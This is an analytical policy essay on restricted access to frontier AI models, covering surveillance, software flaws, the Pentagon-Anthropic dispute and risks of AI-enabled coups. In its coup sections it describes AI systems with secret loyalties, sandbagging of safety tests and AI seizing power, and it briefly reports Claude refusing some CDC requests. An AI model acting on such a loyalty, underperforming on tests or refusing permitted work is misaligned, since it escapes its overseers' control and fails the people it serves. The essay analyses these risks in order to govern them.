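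These accounts show what officials wanted or bought, but give little evidence of how well the tools work. None of these uses required the hacking functions that developers restrict, so giving more security teams access to those functions would do almost nothing to limit these uses.

### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. The documents revealed huge programmes for monitoring online communications. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tested whether the news discouraged people from reading about terrorism, even though such reading is legal. He chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords on a Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, more than 81 million in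 all.

His method, an interrupted time series, fits an equation to the monthly totals:

Views = b₀ + b₁ × month + b₂ × (1 after the disclosures, 0 before) + b₃ × (months since the disclosures) + error

Here b₁ is the earlier trend, b₂ is any sudden rise or fall, and b₃ is the change in the trend afterwards.

Monthly views fell immediately by 995,085, or more than 30%, while the trend stayed about the same. But the article on Hamas distorted the totals because its readership surged during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Without that article, the immediate fall was just under 25%, and the trend changed from a rise of 41,421 views a month before the fall to a decline of 26,092 a month after it. The evidence for a lasting effect depends on excluding the Hamas article.

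Views of all English Wikipedia articles fell by 15% in the same month, which leaves about ten percentage points that general traffic doesn't explain. Penney also found that views of 30 of the more privacy-sensitive articles fell by about 26%, while views of articles on infrastructure fell by only 2%. Views of articles on domestic security agencies fell by 19% in one version of the test, or 7% after a correction for the similarity between neighbouring months, and neither fall was statistically significant. The comparisons support his explanation, but 32 monthly totals are too few to establish the size of the effect. He also had no true control group, since the surveillance could have affected anyone online.

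The study is good evidence that people doing nothing wrong may change what they read when they learn about surveillance. It doesn't measure how they would respond if they knew that a model could interpret every page they opened. The effect might be larger, since readers in 2013 could assume that no human would look at most of their browsing, or it might fade as people got used to the idea. Penney asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them, and the average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the midpoint.

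### Police AI and unrest in China

The best evidence so far that AI helps a state control people comes from a study of facial recognition in China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. They found that local police bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest.

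Police buy AI where there is unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but which the police don't control. They predicted local unrest from 18 weather variables and whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day, then checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI.

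The same weather led to fewer additional incidents in districts where police had more AI. A spell of weather that would add ten incidents in a district with an average amount of police AI would add only seven or eight in a district one standard deviation above average. Where police had combined AI with cameras, the effect of the weather fell by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by schools, banks and hospitals. In two of the four versions of the main test, the result met only a weak standard of statistical significance.

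The study also found that companies that received their first police contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over two years than they otherwise would have, including commercial ones. This loop fits the definition of entrenchment, because unrest led to purchases, and the purchases led to better products that the government could then buy. Local police forces hired fewer people the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

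Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Police forces didn't acquire AI at random, so other differences between places might explain part of the result. The data also predate the language models that can read messages and answer an officer's questions. The government had no monopoly on facial recognition, which 7,837 Chinese companies were making. Its power came from combining this widely available product with cameras, identity records and the police.

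In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu compared changes in Chinese counties as an earlier digital surveillance system reached them at different times. After it arrived, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu's explanation is that a ruler who doesn't know who his opponents are has to keep everyone reasonably content. Once he can identify them, he can arrest a few people and spend less on the rest.

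Surveillance could therefore leave people worse off even if they never protest and no one watches them personally. AI that identified opponents more accurately would strengthen this mechanism. But the system wasn't assigned to counties at random, and China's courts and press are much weaker checks on the state than those of a functioning democracy, so neither Chinese study is enough to predict what the same tools would do in a country like France.

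### Flaws that a state may prefer to keep

States also need a way into people's devices, which gives them a conflict of interest over software flaws. If the NSA finds a flaw in a popular phone, it can tell the manufacturer, which will fix it for everyone, or keep quiet and use it to spy. It usually can't do both, because a patch that protects Americans also protects the foreign general whose phone the agency wants to read.

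The United States decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, the process works roughly as follows:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, unknown to the public, reports it to a secretariat at the NSA.
2. The secretariat informs the other agencies, which have five business days to say whether they have an interest in it.
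3. Their experts try to agree whether to disclose the flaw or keep it. If they can't, a review board, which a White House official chairs, decides.
4. The government normally tells the manufacturer within seven business days of a decision to disclose. If it keeps the flaw, the board reconsiders every year.

When US agencies decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret, they weigh its value for intelligence and policing against how many people use the software, how easily someone else could find the flaw, and how much harm it could do. The departments of Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security take part, so the intelligence agencies don't decide alone. But every participant belongs to the executive branch, the process is based on policy rather than statute, and agreements with companies or foreign governments can exempt a flaw from the normal rules.

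The public has little evidence about the results of the US government's decisions to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its review, but that figure doesn't show how dangerous the others were. According to the first official annual count, the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had reviewed in earlier years. The count didn't include the number of flaws that agencies kept.

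EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing, shows what can go wrong. According to the Washington Post, the agency used it for more than five years, and former employees described the intelligence it produced as extraordinary. After learning of the exploit's theft, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May, North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry, malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England. In June, Russia's military used it in the NotPetya attack, which caused an estimated $10 billion of damage.

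Users who hadn't installed the patch after two months share some responsibility, though earlier disclosure would have given them years to do so. EternalBlue shows that an agency can lose control of such a tool, and that strangers then suffer much of the harm. It doesn't prove that keeping the flaw secret was a mistake from the start, because nobody outside the agency can measure how valuable the intelligence was.

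The arrangements of 2026 could give the US government early knowledge of many more flaws. The June executive order provides for early access to models, and any flaw the NSA found with a model during that access would be the agency's own discovery. The order's clearinghouse would also let officials see companies' findings before everyone had a patch.

Reviewing every flaw that AI companies report would strain the government's review process. Anthropic alone reported 5,087 open-source flaws by early November, about 130 times as many as the government disclosed in the 2023 fiscal year. Experts from ten departments can't meet about each one. The process can handle this volume if flaws go straight to the maintainers unless an agency objects. If flaws are held until the government decides, it will have a growing list of them that it could use to break into other people's computers.

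AI weakens the case for an agency to keep a software flaw secret. The 2017 RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* estimated that outsiders would rediscover about 5.7% of a stockpile of flaws each year, which would leave three quarters still secret after five years. Another team's estimate that year, based on different software, was at least 15% a year, which would leave at most about 44% secret after five years. But if one model can find a flaw, a rival's model can probably find it too, and an open-weight model can probably do so soon afterwards. An agency should therefore expect to be the only one that knows about an AI-found flaw for a much shorter time.

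Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. A 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry passes these reports to bodies with ties to the intelligence services. In the United States, there is no public evidence that the NSA has exploited a flaw found by a company's AI, and developers can still warn manufacturers directly. That freedom is an important safeguard because a manufacturer that knows about a flaw can fix it without the government's permission.

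### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

If laws restrict a state too little, a supplier might impose its own limits, as Anthropic tried to do. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company's terms allowed the military to use Claude for purposes including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision.

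In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company didn't consider Claude reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law wasn't written to address. For example, the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. A model that joins millions of such records might produce a detailed picture of people's lives without anyone breaking the law.

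Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a company vetoing a government's decisions, telling Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. His objection has some merit, since Americans can vote out a president but not Anthropic's management. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

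Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or else might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The threats conflicted, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for the Pentagon's classified network, saying that the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance.

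Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, under different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could secretly access a deployed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. That left only its lack of trust in a company that had criticised it publicly. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

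The federal appeals court in Washington had taken a different view since April, when it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges at the May hearing suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were reason enough.

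Those two judges formed the majority on 25 September. They found that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude's continued use in its systems, including by contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote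 on 20 November.

Even a complete victory in court would give Anthropic little control over surveillance. The California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier, so its ruling protects only a company's right to refuse without being punished. Anthropic's restrictions were also weak while they lasted, because they existed only in the contract. The company couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon was using Claude, so it would have had to learn about a violation from someone else.

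Restrictions built into a model are harder to ignore than rules about its use. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But a government can demand a version without such refusals, as the Pentagon has done, or take an open-weight model and remove the refusals itself.

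A supplier's refusal works best when the state has no good substitute, which is also when the supplier has the most power over everyone else. With several suppliers, refusal can still cause delay and start a public argument, as Anthropic's did. Punishing a company for refusing may discourage others from doing the same. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic's petition warns of this.

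### What access checks reveal about users

The identity checks for restricted models also create records, including independent researchers' passports and photographs, and developers monitor what approved users do. Together, this information could show who is investigating which product and which flaws they have found but not yet reported.

For most security teams this is a small burden. It's much greater for a researcher who examines government spyware on activists' phones, perhaps while living under the government that bought it. She may have worked under a pseudonym for years. If officials can obtain the developer's records with a court order, or thieves can steal them, her application could expose both her and the people she helps. Like escrowed keys, identity records collected for safety become a target for thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that attackers had broken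 into a supplier's systems and might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents.

Developers need logs to notice when an approved user has started attacking hospitals. But a lone researcher has to accept far closer scrutiny from the developer than a defence agency does. The safeguard on Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security agencies, only records a risk score for each request. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the safeguard can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

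### When courts, legislatures and repairs protect citizens

Defenders of state access reply that democracies already have institutions for limiting surveillance. These institutions sometimes work. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records was unlawful, and Congress ended the programme in its existing form a month later. In 2023 the government released an opinion by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court describing more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of one database, including searches for people connected with protests. Overseers could find the abuse because the FBI had kept a record of its searches.

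The phone-records case also depended on Snowden, whose documents let the plaintiffs prove that the government had collected their data. American courts often refuse to hear a challenge without such proof. Penney traces this to *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), in which the Supreme Court held that people can't sue merely because surveillance makes them afraid to speak. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court dismissed another challenge because the plaintiffs' fear of being watched was too speculative. Richards calls this a "brutal paradox", since the plaintiffs must prove the harm and only the government knows whom it is watching. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA in 2015 and eventually lost because the evidence was a state secret.

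Courts and legislatures can restrain AI surveillance if someone independent can inspect the searches, if the law covers data the state buys as well as data it seizes, and if judges will examine national security claims. The two Anthropic rulings show how much courts can differ on the last condition. Search logs also need to change. An old database search might involve one person's file, but an officer who asks a model which residents attended two meetings has searched the whole city with one question. A log that counts this as one search leaves out most of what an overseer needs to know.

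Another reply is that reserved AI can protect citizens from their own governments. Spyware such as Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to states, gets into phones through unpatched flaws. When Apple or Google fixes a flaw, dissidents get the patch along with other users. Both companies were among the first Glasswing partners. In Serbia, police used tools from the company Cellebrite to unlock a student protester's phone through flaws in Android. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that its investigation had helped Google identify the flaws and get them fixed.

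This reply holds when the state needs to break into a device, the manufacturer learns about the flaw, and the patch reaches the owner in time. It is weaker if an intelligence agency is told about the flaw early, or if the phone is too old to receive updates. It doesn't apply to records that others hold. Even if a protester's phone is fully patched, it still connects to masts that log her location, her bank still stores each purchase, and she still walks past cameras that the police control.

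## Exclusive access and the illegal seizure of power

Surveillance strengthens a government already in office, but exclusive access to advanced AI could also help a small group take over a state illegally. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how this might happen. They think company executives, heads of state and military officials are most likely to try, and that they could succeed even in an established democracy.

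Their argument about exclusive access concerns AI that is better than the best human experts at cyber offence, strategic planning, persuasion and weapons design. If everyone had such AI, rival groups could keep one another in check. If only a few people had it, they would need fewer accomplices to seize power, their lead over everyone else could grow, and the people meant to watch them would have weaker tools. A successful coup would also remove the elections and independent courts through which people can usually take power back.

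### Fewer people have to cooperate

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to help. Davidson and colleagues think reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

A plot that needs many people is also hard to keep secret. If, for illustration, each person who knows about it independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.7% with 500 people and 82% with 20. AI that could do the work of the other 480 would therefore make secrecy far more likely.

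The supply of such AI workers could be enormous. Davidson and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that the largest AI company will have enough chips by 2030 for about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies of an expert. The estimate is very imprecise, but even a million is far more staff than a plotter could recruit in secret.

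Such a workforce could draft laws, write propaganda and plan, but it couldn't physically take control of a capital. Davidson and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of coup. In the first, the armed forces already rely on fully autonomous weapons, and whoever controls enough of these weapons needs no soldiers. In the second, AI helps with a conventional coup or with backsliding, in which elected leaders gradually dismantle the limits on their power. Here AI replaces advisers and administrators, but the leader still needs armed people to obey, or at least not to intervene.

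### The holders' lead grows

Only a few companies can build frontier models, and Davidson and colleagues expect that number to shrink. They cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A government worried about spies might also merge the leading projects into one.

The largest effect could come from AI that does AI research. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully takes over this research, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years. A competitor four months behind would then be about as far behind as GPT-2 was behind the first ChatGPT. Open-weight models now trail by six or seven months in hacking, and that lag would matter much more at that speed. The leader could also use its advantage to buy more chips or lobby for restrictions on competitors.

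Access could narrow inside a company too. As models become more dangerous, the company has good reason to limit which employees can use them without safeguards. But a chief executive could demand an exemption, as could a head of state on grounds of national security. Once AI replaces the researchers, fewer employees need access. Limiting access to prevent misuse by staff can then leave fewer people able to notice if their boss misuses the models. The leaked White House framework has this problem because it would have developers limit employees' access during a review. It would also have developers keep logs, but these help only if they are read by someone the boss can't dismiss.

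The lead could instead shrink for several reasons. More than twenty groups have trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two thirds each year, and thieves may steal a model. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge these points but find them less convincing than the reasons for concentration.

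The evidence from 2026 so far mostly counts against the idea that one company will have exclusive access to advanced AI capabilities. In June, Cotra (2026) observed in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a few months of one another. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, so neither had that ability to itself. Cotra still thinks the leading company could gain unprecedented power if AI speeds up AI research enough. Today's close race is weak evidence against that argument, which concerns what happens after the speed-up begins.

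### Watchdogs can't match them

Auditors, legislators and journalists can object only to what they can detect. Cotra compares them to police, who need cars to catch criminals in cars. If AI hides fraud among millions of transactions, an auditor will probably need AI to find it.

An auditor may not know which model to examine. When Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025, companies didn't have to disclose what their internal models could do. An executive could also instruct a model to do badly on purpose in safety tests. If one company were far ahead, only its own experts would know enough to discover this.

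Exclusive access also worsens two other dangers, singular and secret loyalties in AI systems. A system has a singular loyalty if it obeys one leader over the law or the institution it serves. A head of state with exclusive access to an AI adviser could more easily get such systems adopted. A system has a secret loyalty if it serves someone while appearing to serve everybody. A chief executive with exclusive access to AI researchers could build in a secret loyalty that auditors fail to find.

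Watchdogs also benefit from AI. Feldstein (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, argues that AI lets rulers repress people faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but also helps activists organise and makes corruption much harder to hide. A journalist doesn't need the best model to search 10,000 public contracts for companies owned by a minister's relatives.

That works because the contracts are public. With a secret internal model, the journalist has nothing to search. A good auditor with somewhat weaker AI could still catch a great deal if the company had to hand over its logs, training data and code. Having weaker models therefore prevents watchdogs from doing their job only if they also lack information, or if the gap between the models is very large.

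### What restricted models can do in 2026

Davidson and colleagues say all of this depends on AI with capabilities "far beyond those we see today". Models have improved a lot in the 20 months since, though unevenly across the four abilities.

Of the AI capabilities that could help a group seize power illegally, hacking is the closest to being realized, since restricted models are now better than most experts at parts of it. But seizing power means controlling a country, which is much harder than breaking into a company.

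The access programmes hardly restrict help with strategy and persuasion. Anthropic's filters don't cover them, so its public model should be almost as good at them as the restricted one. A politician planning to ignore an election result can ask a public model for advice, but so can the opposition, the courts and the press. For now, only a model that its developer hasn't released in any form could give someone exclusive access to strategic advice.

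The military step is probably the furthest away. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues judged that military systems weren't autonomous or widespread enough for someone to stage a coup by taking control of them. None of the restricted access programmes gives its members command of weapons or soldiers. A bank with Mythos 5.2, for example, gets a very good tool for testing its network.

So the argument doesn't describe what today's trusted partners could do, though it is uncertain how long this will remain true. In Patel (2026), Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, who recently joined OpenAI's board, puts the chance at one in three that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. This is one expert's estimate of what the AI could do, including against everyone's wishes. But even a much lower chance would be a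 reason to settle, before such a system exists, who may use it, because access rules that are harmless with today's models could be dangerous with next year's.

### The debate over Mythos and Glasswing

In spring 2026, some people in online discussions of AI governance argued that Mythos Preview had already made certain coups more plausible. They reasoned that the model does work that used to require a team of skilled hackers, so a plot needs fewer people. A small group might not need overwhelming force if it could disrupt important systems at the right moment.

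On this argument, Project Glasswing is partly a remedy, because it lets the organisations that run those systems repair them before attackers have comparable models. It also sets a good precedent for other developers. But it lets Anthropic decide who gets to prepare. Plotters would have a reason to pressure or infiltrate a company with that power, and a company's voluntary good behaviour is a weaker safeguard than accountability to others.

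The main weakness in this argument is the step from disruption to control, because disabling a system doesn't make a general obey. Suppose a coup needs 30 technicians and 3,000 soldiers and officials. A model that replaces 27 of the technicians reduces the number of people needed by less than 1%. That reduction would matter more if technicians were the hardest people to recruit, or if a crisis had already divided the army and a short disruption could decide the outcome.

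The argument also combines the worry that small groups everywhere will soon have powerful hacking tools, which is a reason to restrict access, with the worry that only one group will have them, which is a reason to share. Glasswing's members mostly used the model to fix software that parliaments, newspapers and courts also run, which makes those institutions harder for anyone, including Anthropic, to attack later.

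The US government can overrule Anthropic. On 12 June it forced the company to take its two best models offline within hours. That makes a coup by an AI company look less likely, but it is hardly reassuring about a coup by a head of government.

### The Forethought estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an analysis from Forethought's newsletter, estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend.

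Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes led only by a company leader add up to about 8%. They are less likely mainly because a government can notice that one of its companies is growing too powerful and act against it.

The assumptions make a large difference. Someone who thought there was an 80% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance that researchers solve alignment if it comes, would put the chance that both happen and this outcome follows at about 9% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23). The 60% of cases where at least one condition isn't met aren't safe, because the AI systems themselves might take power if alignment fails.

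nonplus explains that the ranges around the figures are wide, and that they mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into parts can expose an inconsistency, but it doesn't turn guesses into data. Suppose an analyst multiplies a 30% chance that a leader tries, a 30% chance of success and a 50% chance that nobody reverses the result. The answer is 4.5%. A colleague who says 50%, 50% and 70% gets 17.5%, and no evidence available today could show which of them is right.

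Forecasters can estimate the risk of an ordinary coup from a long record of attempts, but no such record exists for superintelligence, and if the outcome occurred, it would be too late to improve the forecast. The figures are useful as one informed person's opinion. The ranking of the routes deserves more weight than the totals because others can check the reason for it, which is that governments have police, armies and legal powers that companies lack.

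That reason applies to restricted access. Under the June executive order, officials can get a model first and help choose who gets it next. One of the largest routes to an illegal seizure of power involves a democratic government and a leading AI company, and the order brings the two together while few others have the model. They can also restrain each other, but when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the government punished it and quickly found another supplier. A company's refusal is therefore an unreliable safeguard against a determined head of government.

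### Fewer holders, better chances

Restricting a capability reduces the number of people who could misuse it, but it may help each of them succeed, because fewer others can resist with comparable tools. A simple formula shows the trade-off:

Expected seizures = holders × chance that each tries × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose 1,000 people have a powerful AI, each has a 1% chance of trying to seize power, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of seizures is 0.01. Now suppose a restriction cuts the number of holders to ten and raises the chance of success to 20%. The number of holders falls by a factor of 100, but each attempt is 200 times more likely to succeed, so the expected number of seizures doubles to 0.02.

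All the inputs are invented, and modest changes reverse the result:

| Case | Holders | Chance that each tries | Chance of success | Expected seizures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide access | 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Narrow access | 10 | 1% | 20% | 0.02 |
| Narrow access with a smaller lead | 10 | 1% | 5% | 0.005 |
| Narrow access with effective vetting | 10 | 0.25% | 20% | 0.005 |
| Narrow access that attracts the ambitious | 10 | 3% | 20% | 0.06 |
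| Even narrower access | 4 | 1% | 20% | 0.008 |

With ten holders, narrow access is safer if the chance that an attempt to seize power succeeds stays below 10%, or if vetting and monitoring more than halve the chance that each holder tries. Cutting the number of holders further can also help, as the last row shows, but only if success doesn't become more likely again. It probably would, since each remaining holder would face fewer equals.

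The chance of success matters most when judging today's programmes. It depends on how far ahead the holders are, and rivals now catch up within months. If a restriction cut the number of holders from 1,000 to 200 and only doubled the chance of success, from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected number of seizures would fall by 60%. By this formula, restricting a hacking model like Mythos lowers the risk. Sharing would lower it only for a system that gave its holders an overwhelming advantage, such as the AI that Davidson and colleagues assume.

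The chance that each holder tries to seize power is harder to assess. Vetting can reject people with criminal records, but nobody vets the chief executive or the president. Davidson and colleagues add that leaders might start out wanting only moderate power and consider a coup only once they see a clear opportunity. If so, exclusive access could itself make leaders more likely to attempt one.

The number of holders is hard to count. Glasswing had about 200 member organisations in June, each with many employees, but the developer limits what they may do and can cut off their access. For a coup, the relevant holders are the people who can use a model without safeguards or monitoring. There may be only a handful of them, and adding 1,000 monitored security teams wouldn't change that number. Ten holders who conspire are one group with a better chance of success, but the formula treats them as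 ten separate risks.

A developer might try to withhold a dangerous capability from everyone. Davidson and colleagues warn that this works only if nobody can get around the safeguards. If one insider can, the capability has a single holder, which they consider the most dangerous number. They would rather have several trusted parties hold and monitor such a capability than leave it with one.

### Harms the formula omits

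Wide access also leads to crimes unrelated to seizing power. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of using the AI for a serious attack, such as shutting down a hospital. The expected number of attacks is then 20 with 1,000 holders and 0.2 with ten. In the first example above, narrow access would therefore prevent an average of 19.8 attacks and add an average of 0.01 seizures. Wide access would be better only for someone who considers one seizure worse than about 2,000 such attacks.

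That view isn't absurd if the seizure is permanent. Davidson and colleagues fear that coup leaders could use AI to stay in power indefinitely, and that a coup in the leading AI country could lead to control of the world. But most seizures might be much less severe, and the formula assigns a value of one to any seizure, whether it collapses after a week or lasts for centuries.

People can also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states have served human interests largely because they needed people to take part. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies and governments will come under pressure to replace people, and those that resist will lose to competitors that don't. Voters and consumers could gradually lose their influence without anyone planning it. The formula gives this outcome a risk of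 zero because nobody attempts to seize power.

Hadshar described an intermediate case to 80,000 Hours. Elections continue, and the candidate who offers people the best material benefits wins. Voters accept this because they are getting rich. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. No soldier has disobeyed the constitution, so a safeguard that monitors only for coups wouldn't detect the change.

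## Ways to prevent misuse without concentrating power

A developer or government that restricts a dangerous model can choose rules that give it less power over everyone else. These rules have to prevent most of the misuse that justified the restriction, and they should also weaken at least one premise of the entrenchment argument: that holders have a real advantage, that they can turn it into further power, that they or their allies control entry, or that outsiders can't catch up or leave.

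### Public criteria, reasons and appeals

The smallest change limits the gatekeeper's discretion without changing the number of users. The gatekeeper publishes its criteria, tells each rejected applicant which one it failed, and accepts an independent reviewer's decision on any appeal. This weakens holders' control over entry, because they can no longer refuse a competitor or critic without a reason that someone else can check.

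The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms that remove a user's post to give a reason and consider a complaint. The user can then go to an independent dispute body, although its rulings don't bind the platform. In American AI policy, the Center for American Progress has called for judicial review of government restrictions, but OpenAI and Anthropic still judge applications to their own programmes.

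Appeals are harder when the reason for refusing access is secret, as when an informant has told an intelligence agency that a foreign state controls the applicant. British courts handle some secret evidence with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the evidence and argue for the person who can't. This is much better than no hearing, but it is a poor substitute for an open one, because once the advocates have seen the evidence they generally can't discuss it with that person, who may be the only one able to explain an innocent payment or meeting.

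Developers can still prevent almost as much misuse as before, because unsafe applicants still fail and a developer can suspend a suspicious account immediately and hear the appeal afterwards. The main drawback is that dishonest applicants learn what they have to fake.

### Access for anyone who passes a test

A gatekeeper that publishes its criteria may still be free to refuse applicants who meet them. Under "may-issue" gun laws in some American states, for example, officials could deny a carry permit to a qualified applicant who hadn't shown a special need. The Supreme Court struck down New York's version of this rule in 2022. In "shall-issue" states, officials must grant a permit to anyone who meets the legal requirements.

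In practice, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Defense Access tier come close to accepting every applicant who meets their criteria, but either company can change its rules. Under the Digital Services Act, a national regulator, rather than the platform, decides whether researchers who want data from very large platforms are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. A regulator could judge applications for restricted AI in the same way, but the law would have to stop the government from interfering in those decisions to exclude its critics.

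This arrangement prevents less misuse than a very short list of users would, because it admits many more people. In the earlier illustration, there was a 0.2% chance of at least one disastrous attack with 200 users. With 100,000 users, the chance is 63%, or about 10% if the test keeps out nine in ten would-be attackers. The arrangement is therefore better suited to functions that do limited harm in the wrong hands, such as confirming a flaw on a test server, than to attacks on live power grids.

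A test based on passports also shuts out researchers who have good reason to stay anonymous. A university or a known human rights organisation could vouch for them without giving their names to the developer, if it accepted responsibility for what they did.

### Restrictions with an expiry date

An expiry clause ends a restriction on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. This shifts the burden of proof from outsiders to the gatekeeper, who has to show that the danger persists. The clause mainly weakens the premise that outsiders can't catch up.

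An expiry date makes legislators decide whether to renew a power, but they can renew it every time. The NSA based its bulk collection of phone records on section 215 of the US Patriot Act, which was due to expire on 1 June 2015. That deadline forced the vote that ended the programme in its existing form. Section 215's expanded powers lapsed in March 2020 when Congress failed to renew them again. But Congress renewed section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows surveillance of foreigners abroad, in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and the 2024 renewal widened the range of companies that must help with it.

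Deadlines can also speed up repairs. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days before it publishes the details, whether or not a patch exists. Google reported that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws the team found in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Other pressures may explain part of the improvement. A volunteer with hundreds of AI-found flaws to fix couldn't respond to the same deadline the way a large company can.

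The main drawback of an expiry date is that a dangerous function may become available before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic paused its general releases in November because it lacked adequate classifiers, and a fixed date would have forced it to release an unsafe model or ask for more time. Someone other than the developer should therefore decide whether to grant extra time, based on how close open-weight models are to the same capability and how many serious flaws remain unrepaired. If open models have caught up, there is little reason to renew the restriction, even if repairs are far behind.

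### Sharing with legislatures, courts and civil society

When general release would be too risky, Davidson and colleagues want developers to share a capability with auditors, AI safety institutes and representatives of both the executive and the legislature. Information about what a company's models can do should go to legislators from all major parties, so that the governing party doesn't control it.

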